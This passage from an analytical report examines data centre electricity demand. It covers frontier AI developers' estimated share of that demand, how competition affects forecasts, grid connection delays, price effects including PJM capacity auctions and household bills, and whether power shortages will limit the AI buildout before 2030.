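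Data centre electricity use then began growing again. Berkeley Lab estimates that it more than tripled between 2016 and 2024, to 192 TWh, which is growth of about 16% a year. The reference forecast for 2030 requires about 22% a year. That is an acceleration, but a much smaller one than a forecaster in 2016 would have had to assume to predict the growth that followed.

Data centres now have less room for the savings that kept their electricity use flat in the 2010s. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for sites with AI equipment, so eliminating all electricity use outside the computing equipment would save only about 13% of the total. Chips and models are still improving quickly, but developers have so far used much of that improvement to do more computing.

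Recent short-term forecasts have been modestly wrong in both directions. BloombergNEF underestimated US capacity at the end of 2025 by 16%. S&P Global had forecast that data centres would be drawing 58 GW of grid power by then, but later counted 64.4 GW. In the other direction, Smith and colleagues now put US use in 2024 at the low end of Berkeley Lab's earlier range, mainly because market researchers reduced their counts of chips already shipped. World use grew in line with the IEA's projection.

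The forecasting record is a good reason to doubt the 2035 figures and any forecast whose starting level is in dispute, but a weaker reason to expect another decade of flat use. In 1999, Huber and Mills predicted a surge from an inflated estimate of electricity use at the time, whereas today's forecasters disagree about how fast a well-documented surge will continue. But the starting levels above still differ by more than a year's growth, and until companies disclose more, a forecaster could again start from an inflated estimate.

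### The frontier developers' share

None of these forecasters reports how much electricity the five frontier developers use. Figures for who owns AI compute don't help much in estimating this. Five large companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, but that includes a lot of compute that frontier developers don't use.

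By a rough estimate, the five developers together use electricity at a rate of about 50 TWh a year. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had 1.4 GW, according to OpenAI's memo. The other three had about 3.2 million H100e between them, which would need about 3.5 GW at OpenAI's ratio of power to compute. That brings the total to 6.8 GW, and the estimate assumes 70% power utilisation and a PUE of 1.2.

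That was about 10% of the power the world's data centres were drawing by the end of the year. The developers' share over all of 2025 was lower, because they had much less capacity in January. If the capacity of all five grew as OpenAI's did, they used about 29 TWh, or 6% of the IEA's figure of 485 TWh for the world's data centres. If nearly all of their capacity was in the United States, it accounted for around 12% of the electricity used by US data centres.

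Two other estimates suggest how uncertain this is. The five developers had between 38 and 51% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Applying that share to AI's estimated 73 to 121 TWh gives 28 to 62 TWh, or 6 to 13% of the world total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that all of those chips need just over 10 GW. At that ratio, the five developers would need about 4 GW and would have used under 4% of the total, though the ratio may leave out some of the equipment around the chips. A range of 4 to 13% for 2025 seems fair, with 6% as the best guess.

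OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's data centre electricity use is almost certainly rising. Outside forecasts put each company at 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. With the same utilisation and PUE, their combined annual rate of use would rise by 49 to 64 TWh during the year. On the IEA's path to 950 TWh, all the world's data centres together add about 75 TWh over the same period. The two companies could account for two-thirds or more of that growth if all their added capacity came from new chips, but less if they took over capacity that others were already using.

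By 2030 the share could be almost anything within a wide range.

| Annual growth in the five developers' capacity | Capacity, end of 2030 | Energy per year | Compared with the IEA's 950 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | 31 GW | 224 TWh | 24% |
| 1.5-fold | 52 GW | 380 TWh | 40% |
| 1.7-fold | 97 GW | 711 TWh | 75% |

The last row uses the growth rate that 22V Research's optimistic path implies for Anthropic. If the frontier developers grew at that rate, only a quarter of the IEA's projected total would be left for all other data centre uses, which consumed far more electricity than that in 2025. Either the frontier developers will grow more slowly, or the IEA's projection is too low.

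### How forecasters treat competition

Xie and colleagues list "AI race" dynamics, hardware innovation and geopolitics among the influences that lie largely outside traditional load forecasting models. EPRI lists adoption, efficiency and the computation that users need as reasons why AI demand is uncertain, but does not list rivalry. Smith and colleagues say that they leave out departures from current trends, such as shifts in market conditions.

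Competition still affects these forecasts indirectly. If developers buy chips to keep up with each other, their orders appear in the shipment figures, their new sites appear in the project lists, and their past spending raises the growth rates that forecasters extrapolate. Forecasters are in effect assuming that rivalry will stay about as strong as it is now. If it weakened, all three methods would overestimate demand, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

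Competition for sites could also make duplicate requests more common. A developer that fears losing a good location to a rival has more reason to apply in several places at once. Planned capacity would then grow faster than the capacity actually built.

Berkeley Lab's projection can help estimate how much a change in competition between developers might affect electricity demand. Smith and colleagues find that 15% fewer AI chips would reduce US electricity use in 2030 by 71 TWh, or almost 5 TWh for each percentage point. In the contest model described earlier, prestige worth half of the commercial prize raises each firm's spending by half. If frontier developers bought 40% of the chips, a 50% rise or fall in their purchases would change total shipments by 20% in the same direction.

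| Case | US data centre use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers buy half as many chips | about 555 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues' reference case | 649 TWh |
| Frontier developers buy half as many again | about 745 TWh |
| Same chips, but training takes 50% of AI servers' power instead of 20% | about 800 TWh |

In the last case, moving chips from customers to research greatly increases energy use, although it had little effect in the earlier calculation. The results differ because Smith and colleagues assume that training keeps servers four times as busy as serving customers does. At the power levels used in the earlier calculation, the same shift would add only about 45 TWh. A race that pushed developers towards research could therefore increase electricity demand by a little or a lot, and better measurements of how much power inference servers draw would settle which.

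Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) tests faster growth without specifying a cause. Raising the annual growth rate by 30% through 2030 increases data centres' share of US generation that year from 10 to 14%. If the growth rate in Berkeley Lab's projection were 30% higher from 2026 onwards, demand would reach about 800 TWh in 2030, and if it were 30% lower, about 520 TWh. That range is nearly as wide as the 521 to 843 TWh that Smith and colleagues get by combining all their uncertainties about chips, lifetimes and power. A moderate change in competition between developers could therefore matter about as much as all these technical uncertainties together, and Smith and colleagues' range doesn't include it.

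The market would dampen the effect of either a faster race or a slowdown on electricity demand. A shortage of chips would limit how much demand a faster race could add. If frontier developers bought fewer chips, prices would fall and other companies would buy some of those left over. A slowdown would also take time to reduce electricity use, because developers have already signed multi-year leases and would keep using the chips they had paid for.

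## Power shortages and other limits on the buildout

In 2026 many data centres can't get electricity on time, although forecasts of demand mostly assume that they can get all they need. Xie and colleagues report that a company can often build a large data centre in 12 to 24 months, while new power plants and transmission lines typically take three to seven years. Developers can afford the electricity, but paying more for it does little to shorten the wait.

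### From request to full power

A developer that wants grid power first asks the local utility for a connection. Engineers then simulate the grid at peak demand with the new site added. If a line or substation would overload, they work out what upgrades are needed and how much they would cost, and the developer decides whether to sign an agreement or withdraw. The utility then builds the upgrades, which can include transmission lines and large transformers (machines that change the voltage). The region also needs enough power plants to serve the site, and the developer needs permits for the buildings and any generators of its own.

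The wait times below come from Xie and colleagues, the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, Fortune (2026) and the law firm Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*.

| Step | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Building the data centre | 1–2 years |
| Connecting a 100 MW site in Northern Virginia | 7 years |
| Large transformer | 2–4 years |
| Large gas turbine | 2–4 years |
| Smaller gas or diesel engines | 1–3 years |
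| New power plant, from connection request to operation | 5 years (median, US plants opened in 2025) |

Some of these steps can overlap, so a developer waits for the slowest one rather than for all of them in turn. The transformer figure is uncertain. Foley & Lardner gives one to three years, but NYU Development Research Institute's *Power Is the First AI Policy* gives four or five years, up from two to two and a half before the AI buildout.

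Much of the delay comes from the queue for studies. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) blames the rule that grid operators take requests in the order they arrive, which can leave a valuable project stuck behind a speculative one. When a project withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the studies for those behind it, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests submitted since 2000. A developer that applies in several places to get ahead of its rivals therefore lengthens the wait for others and possibly for itself.

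In Texas, the queue of large customers grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW a year later, according to Foley & Lardner, and to about 410 GW by April 2026, according to Electrical Contractor. Record demand on the state's main grid was then about 86 GW.

Spare electricity in a region doesn't guarantee a quick connection. Mughees and colleagues point out that a state can have surplus generation while the lines and transformers at a particular site can't safely carry another large load.

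### Can price restrain a race?

One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the bill is

8.76 million MWh × $60 ≈ $526 million

The chips cost far more than the electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system in 2030 will need 9 GW and $200 billion of hardware, or about $22 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, that is $4.4 billion per gigawatt each year, more than eight times the electricity bill. According to Works in Progress, the 1.2 GW Abilene campus will cost well over $40 billion including its buildings, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt.

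The earlier figures for OpenAI and Anthropic give a rough idea of revenue per gigawatt. The second figure is based on the assumption that Anthropic paid as much per gigawatt as OpenAI did.

| For one gigawatt | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Electricity at $60 per MWh | 0.5 |
| Electricity at $120 per MWh | 1.1 |
| What OpenAI paid for compute, 2025 | 13 |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | 10.5 |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate | 22 |

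Doubling the price of electricity would make compute about 4% more expensive. In the contest model, firms spend the same amount whatever compute costs, so each would get about 4% less and nobody's chance of winning would change. Electricity would have to cost about $800 per megawatt-hour to make compute 50% more expensive.

Power prices are surging in the region run by PJM, the largest US grid operator, which serves 13 states and Washington, DC. Utility Dive (2026) reports that the total cost of wholesale power there rose 46% in a year, to $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026. The increase adds about $320 million a year for a 1 GW site, or 2.5% of what OpenAI was paying for 1 GW of compute.

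High prices should also attract new supply, but in PJM they have done so slowly. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants for promising to be available in a future year. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024 to $334 for 2027 (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*). Yet between the last two auctions in the annual report of PJM's independent market monitor, the shortfall against PJM's reserve target grew from about 210 MW to 6,520 MW, Utility Dive reports. In the next auction, in July 2026, the price was again at the cap and the shortfall grew again (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

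The cap weakens the incentive to build. Without it, the 2027 price would have been closer to $530. But a higher price can't speed up a connection study or a turbine factory by much. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), an August report from New Jersey's utility regulator, similarly found that "non-market constraints" were holding back new supply.

Price could still affect when data centres use electricity. The wholesale costs Works in Progress gives for a load of laundry work out to between −$30 and $5,000 per megawatt-hour. Anthropic's revenue comes to about $2,500 for each megawatt-hour its capacity could use, so a developer that paid the wholesale price might do better to pause in the most expensive hours. Price also affects where developers build and which power plants run, but it does little to limit how much compute developers want.

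Delays cost developers far more than high electricity prices do. At OpenAI's 2025 price for compute, a month without 1 GW means losing about $1.1 billion of compute, as much as doubling the electricity price would cost over two years. A developer should usually pay twice as much for power if that lets it start a month sooner.

Delay matters even more in a race. If two developers plan to triple their capacity every year and one falls a year behind, it will have a third as much compute as its rival. In the simplest contest model, that cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 25%. A six-month delay cuts it to 37%. A higher electricity price that both developers pay doesn't change the odds.

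### Ways around the wait

The fastest way to get power is often to generate it on site. According to Works in Progress, xAI's first Memphis data centre could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way. It also cites University of Tennessee researchers, who found that nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived.

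Grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable, so xAI planned to keep the turbines only as a backup once it had a full grid connection. Gas plants also have difficulty following the rapid swings in an AI site's demand, so IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* calls on-site batteries a critical technology for these sites.

It is unclear how much on-site power developers will build. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's 2026 report, lists 70 GW proposed but only 5.6 GW under construction, nearly all of it in the United States. In September, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reported 75 GW of firm equipment orders. Both figures could be right, since buyers order turbines long before they start building. But SemiAnalysis, which published the September count, has also described a surge of turbines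 for sale on the secondary market, so some buyers may have ordered more than they can use.

Other developers pay a utility to build power plants for them. Meta plans 5 GW of compute at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Xie and colleagues report that Entergy, the utility there, has approval for three gas plants totaling about 2.26 GW and up to 1.5 GW of solar, and that Meta's contract covers their costs. The gas plants would supply less than half of the power the campus needs at full size.

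Contracts for power from plants that haven't been built help less before 2030. The IEA reports that data centre operators have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. A contract with a distant wind farm can pay for new generation, but the data centre still needs its own grid connection.

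Moving to a region with more spare grid capacity helps only until other developers do the same. Texas attracted developers partly because its grid operator connects new power plants before finishing every upgrade, provided they reduce their output when lines are full. Even so, the Abilene campus has permits for about 360 MW of its own gas turbines, and by September 2026 Texas had paused connections for new data centre projects.

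A developer can also split a training run over several sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a design for a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each site would need about 830 MW, less than New Carlisle already has. This avoids the limit on how much power one place can supply, but the run still needs 10 GW in total. Epoch AI expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts before they try a run like this.

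Reducing load at peak hours looks like the best option. Grids are built to meet demand in a few extreme hours a year, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%, US grids could free up 76 GW. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University study that found room for roughly 100 GW without new power plants or lines.

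A loss of 0.25% of a year's energy is about 22 hours at full power. For a 1 GW site at OpenAI's 2025 price, the lost compute would be worth about $33 million a year. Agreeing to the cuts would pay for itself in the first year if it let the site open a day sooner.

That seems too good to be true, and Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be doing it if it were easy. Stopping a training run can waste more than the hours it is paused, and customers still want answers during heatwaves. National totals are also a poor guide to whether a particular substation has room. Still, the potential gain is so large that it would be worthwhile even if the real losses were many times higher.

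In January 2026 PJM, a grid operator, announced a "connect and manage" arrangement, under which large customers that bring no new supply may have to cut their electricity use or switch to backup generators when the grid is under stress. Customers that pay for new power plants move through the queue faster.

### Moratoria and special tariffs

A developer with money, chips and a grid connection can still lose its site to local opposition. In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause new hyperscale data centres, the very large ones built by cloud companies, according to a report linked from *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026). Delaware has paused connections above 25 MW while it writes new rules for large customers. The utility AEP Ohio stopped connecting new data centres because its grid couldn't carry them, though Rivera Rivota and colleagues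 reported in June that Ohio was about to end its moratorium and introduce a special tariff.

A tariff is the set of prices and conditions on which a utility serves a type of customer. New tariffs for data centres can require a deposit, or a minimum payment even if the customer uses less power than it asked for. Oregon has passed a law requiring utilities to charge data centres different rates from other industries, and at least six more states are pursuing similar measures.

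The main reason for such terms is that a utility's assets last much longer than most AI contracts. A power plant or line may last 40 to 50 years, whereas Anthropic Direct's leases run for five. If the developer leaves, other customers may have to pay the remaining cost. In January the Trump administration and 13 governors urged PJM to have technology companies bid for 15-year contracts to fund new plants. Contracts of that length would reduce this risk but not remove it.

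Minimum payments also discourage speculative requests, because a developer that applies in four places would risk paying in all four. A frontier developer could easily afford this, so the payments are more likely to shorten the queue than to reduce the amount of compute.

### Who pays on household bills

A new data centre raises other customers' bills if serving it costs more per megawatt-hour than the utility's average, and lowers them if it costs less. Suppose a utility spends $10 billion a year to sell 100 TWh, an average of $100 per megawatt-hour, and a data centre then buys another 10 TWh a year. If serving it costs $0.8 billion a year, the average falls to about $98. If it costs $1.5 billion, the average rises to about $105. A tariff that charges the data centre the full $1.5 billion would leave everyone else at $100.

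Until recently, most of the evidence suggested that growth in electricity demand lowered prices. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2024, states where demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases, because utilities were mainly repairing existing networks and could spread that cost over more sales. One study in their review estimates that a typical 100 MW data centre paid $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. Storms, wildfires and ageing equipment explain much of the rise in bills. Google.org helped fund the review, but the review also covers the evidence against data centres at length.

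Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that found customers in seven PJM states were charged $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects that connect data centres. Many large customers have confidential contracts, so outsiders can't check whether those customers cover their costs.

The strongest evidence comes from PJM's capacity auctions, where the market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four to existing and expected data centres. That is nearly half of the $63.6 billion total reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). The data centres' share added $10.48 to each megawatt-hour of wholesale power in the first seven months of 2026. Ostrovsky puts an average American household's use at about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so its bill would rise by about $110 a year if suppliers passed on the full cost. A 1 GW data centre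 would pay about $92 million more a year, but that is less than 1% of the cost of its compute, so the price rise can hurt households without slowing a developer down.

Most of this increase comes from forecast demand from data centres that aren't running yet. Utility Dive reports that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the December 2025 auction, including $6.2 billion for data centres that hadn't been built. The monitor estimated that speculative forecasts raised the auction price by 61%, compared with 4% for existing and committed data centres (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *Watchdog*, 2026).

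There are signs that those forecasts were too high, which would mean households are paying for demand that may never appear. PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW in a planned emergency purchase, down from 6,800 MW, after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Later in November, the monitor and state consumer advocates urged PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

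The two bodies of evidence mostly cover different conditions. The favourable results come from years when many grids had spare capacity, while PJM's prices come from a market that has run short of it. PJM also sets prices years ahead using forecasts. Texas relies less on forecasts and has had a smaller price increase, despite its many data centres. Data centres can therefore lower bills in one state and raise them in another.

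### Will power slow frontier developers before 2030?

Those who doubt that power shortages will limit the buildout argue mainly that developers have the money and ingenuity to get around them. Ostrovsky argues that companies that can pay for chips can probably pay for power too, and that they can get it in several ways, including gas, solar, batteries and flexible demand. Epoch AI made a similar case in December 2025. It has since found that the record for the largest AI data centre, measured by the power of its computing equipment, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Axios (2026) adds that the United States has met faster growth in electricity demand before, though the power consultant Rob Gramlich cautions that today's growth starts from a much larger base.

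Those who expect power shortages to limit the buildout point to delays that persist despite spending. The NYU institute reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* calls grid connection queues the main reason that otherwise viable AI campuses miss their deadlines. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that US AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and said meeting that need would be a significant challenge, although it was then asking the government for faster permits.

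*PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission of what would happen if data centres did get connected. In the study's worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its planning standard. This result is a warning about how much the grid could bear rather than a forecast of blackouts. Gramlich told Fortune that utilities generally don't connect customers they can't serve reliably, so data centres are more likely to wait or accept a provisional connection.

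A shortage of new power plants does not have to stop the data centre buildout. In the high-demand scenario from Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026), few extra plants open by 2030, so existing gas and coal plants run more to supply the data centres, which increases pollution.

Lovins (2025) argues, against both sides, that the greater danger is wasting hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and power plants nobody needs. His reasons are that demand forecasts are very uncertain and that efficiency roughly quadruples each year. PJM's falling forecasts partly support him. But OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2025 even as its chips became more efficient, so efficiency alone is a weak reason to expect frontier developers to need less power.

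Much of the disagreement about power shortages comes from looking at different companies. A delayed project may belong to a company that has never built a data centre, while frontier developers can often outbid others for sites that already have power, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. Frontier developers can therefore grow for a while even if the industry as a whole is short of power.

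How long that lasts depends on their growth rate. If the five developers' capacity grows by 50% a year from 6.8 GW at the end of 2025, they will need about 54 GW more by the end of 2030, including cooling. The 75 GW of equipment on order would cover that if it all arrived, but other companies ordered some of it, and on-site plants need spare machines. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports a much lower IEA estimate of 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas worldwide, which would cover half at most and leave the rest to the grid. If capacity grows by 70% a year instead, they will need about 108 GW more, and a shortage of power would very probably slow them down.

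Until about 2028, power seems more likely to delay particular sites by months than to determine the developers' total compute, which also depends on chips and financing. After that, the sites needed each year become so large that grid connections requested now may determine how much the developers can build. At 50% annual growth, the five developers would have to add about 21 GW in 2030, roughly two and a half times the power they were using at the end of 2025.
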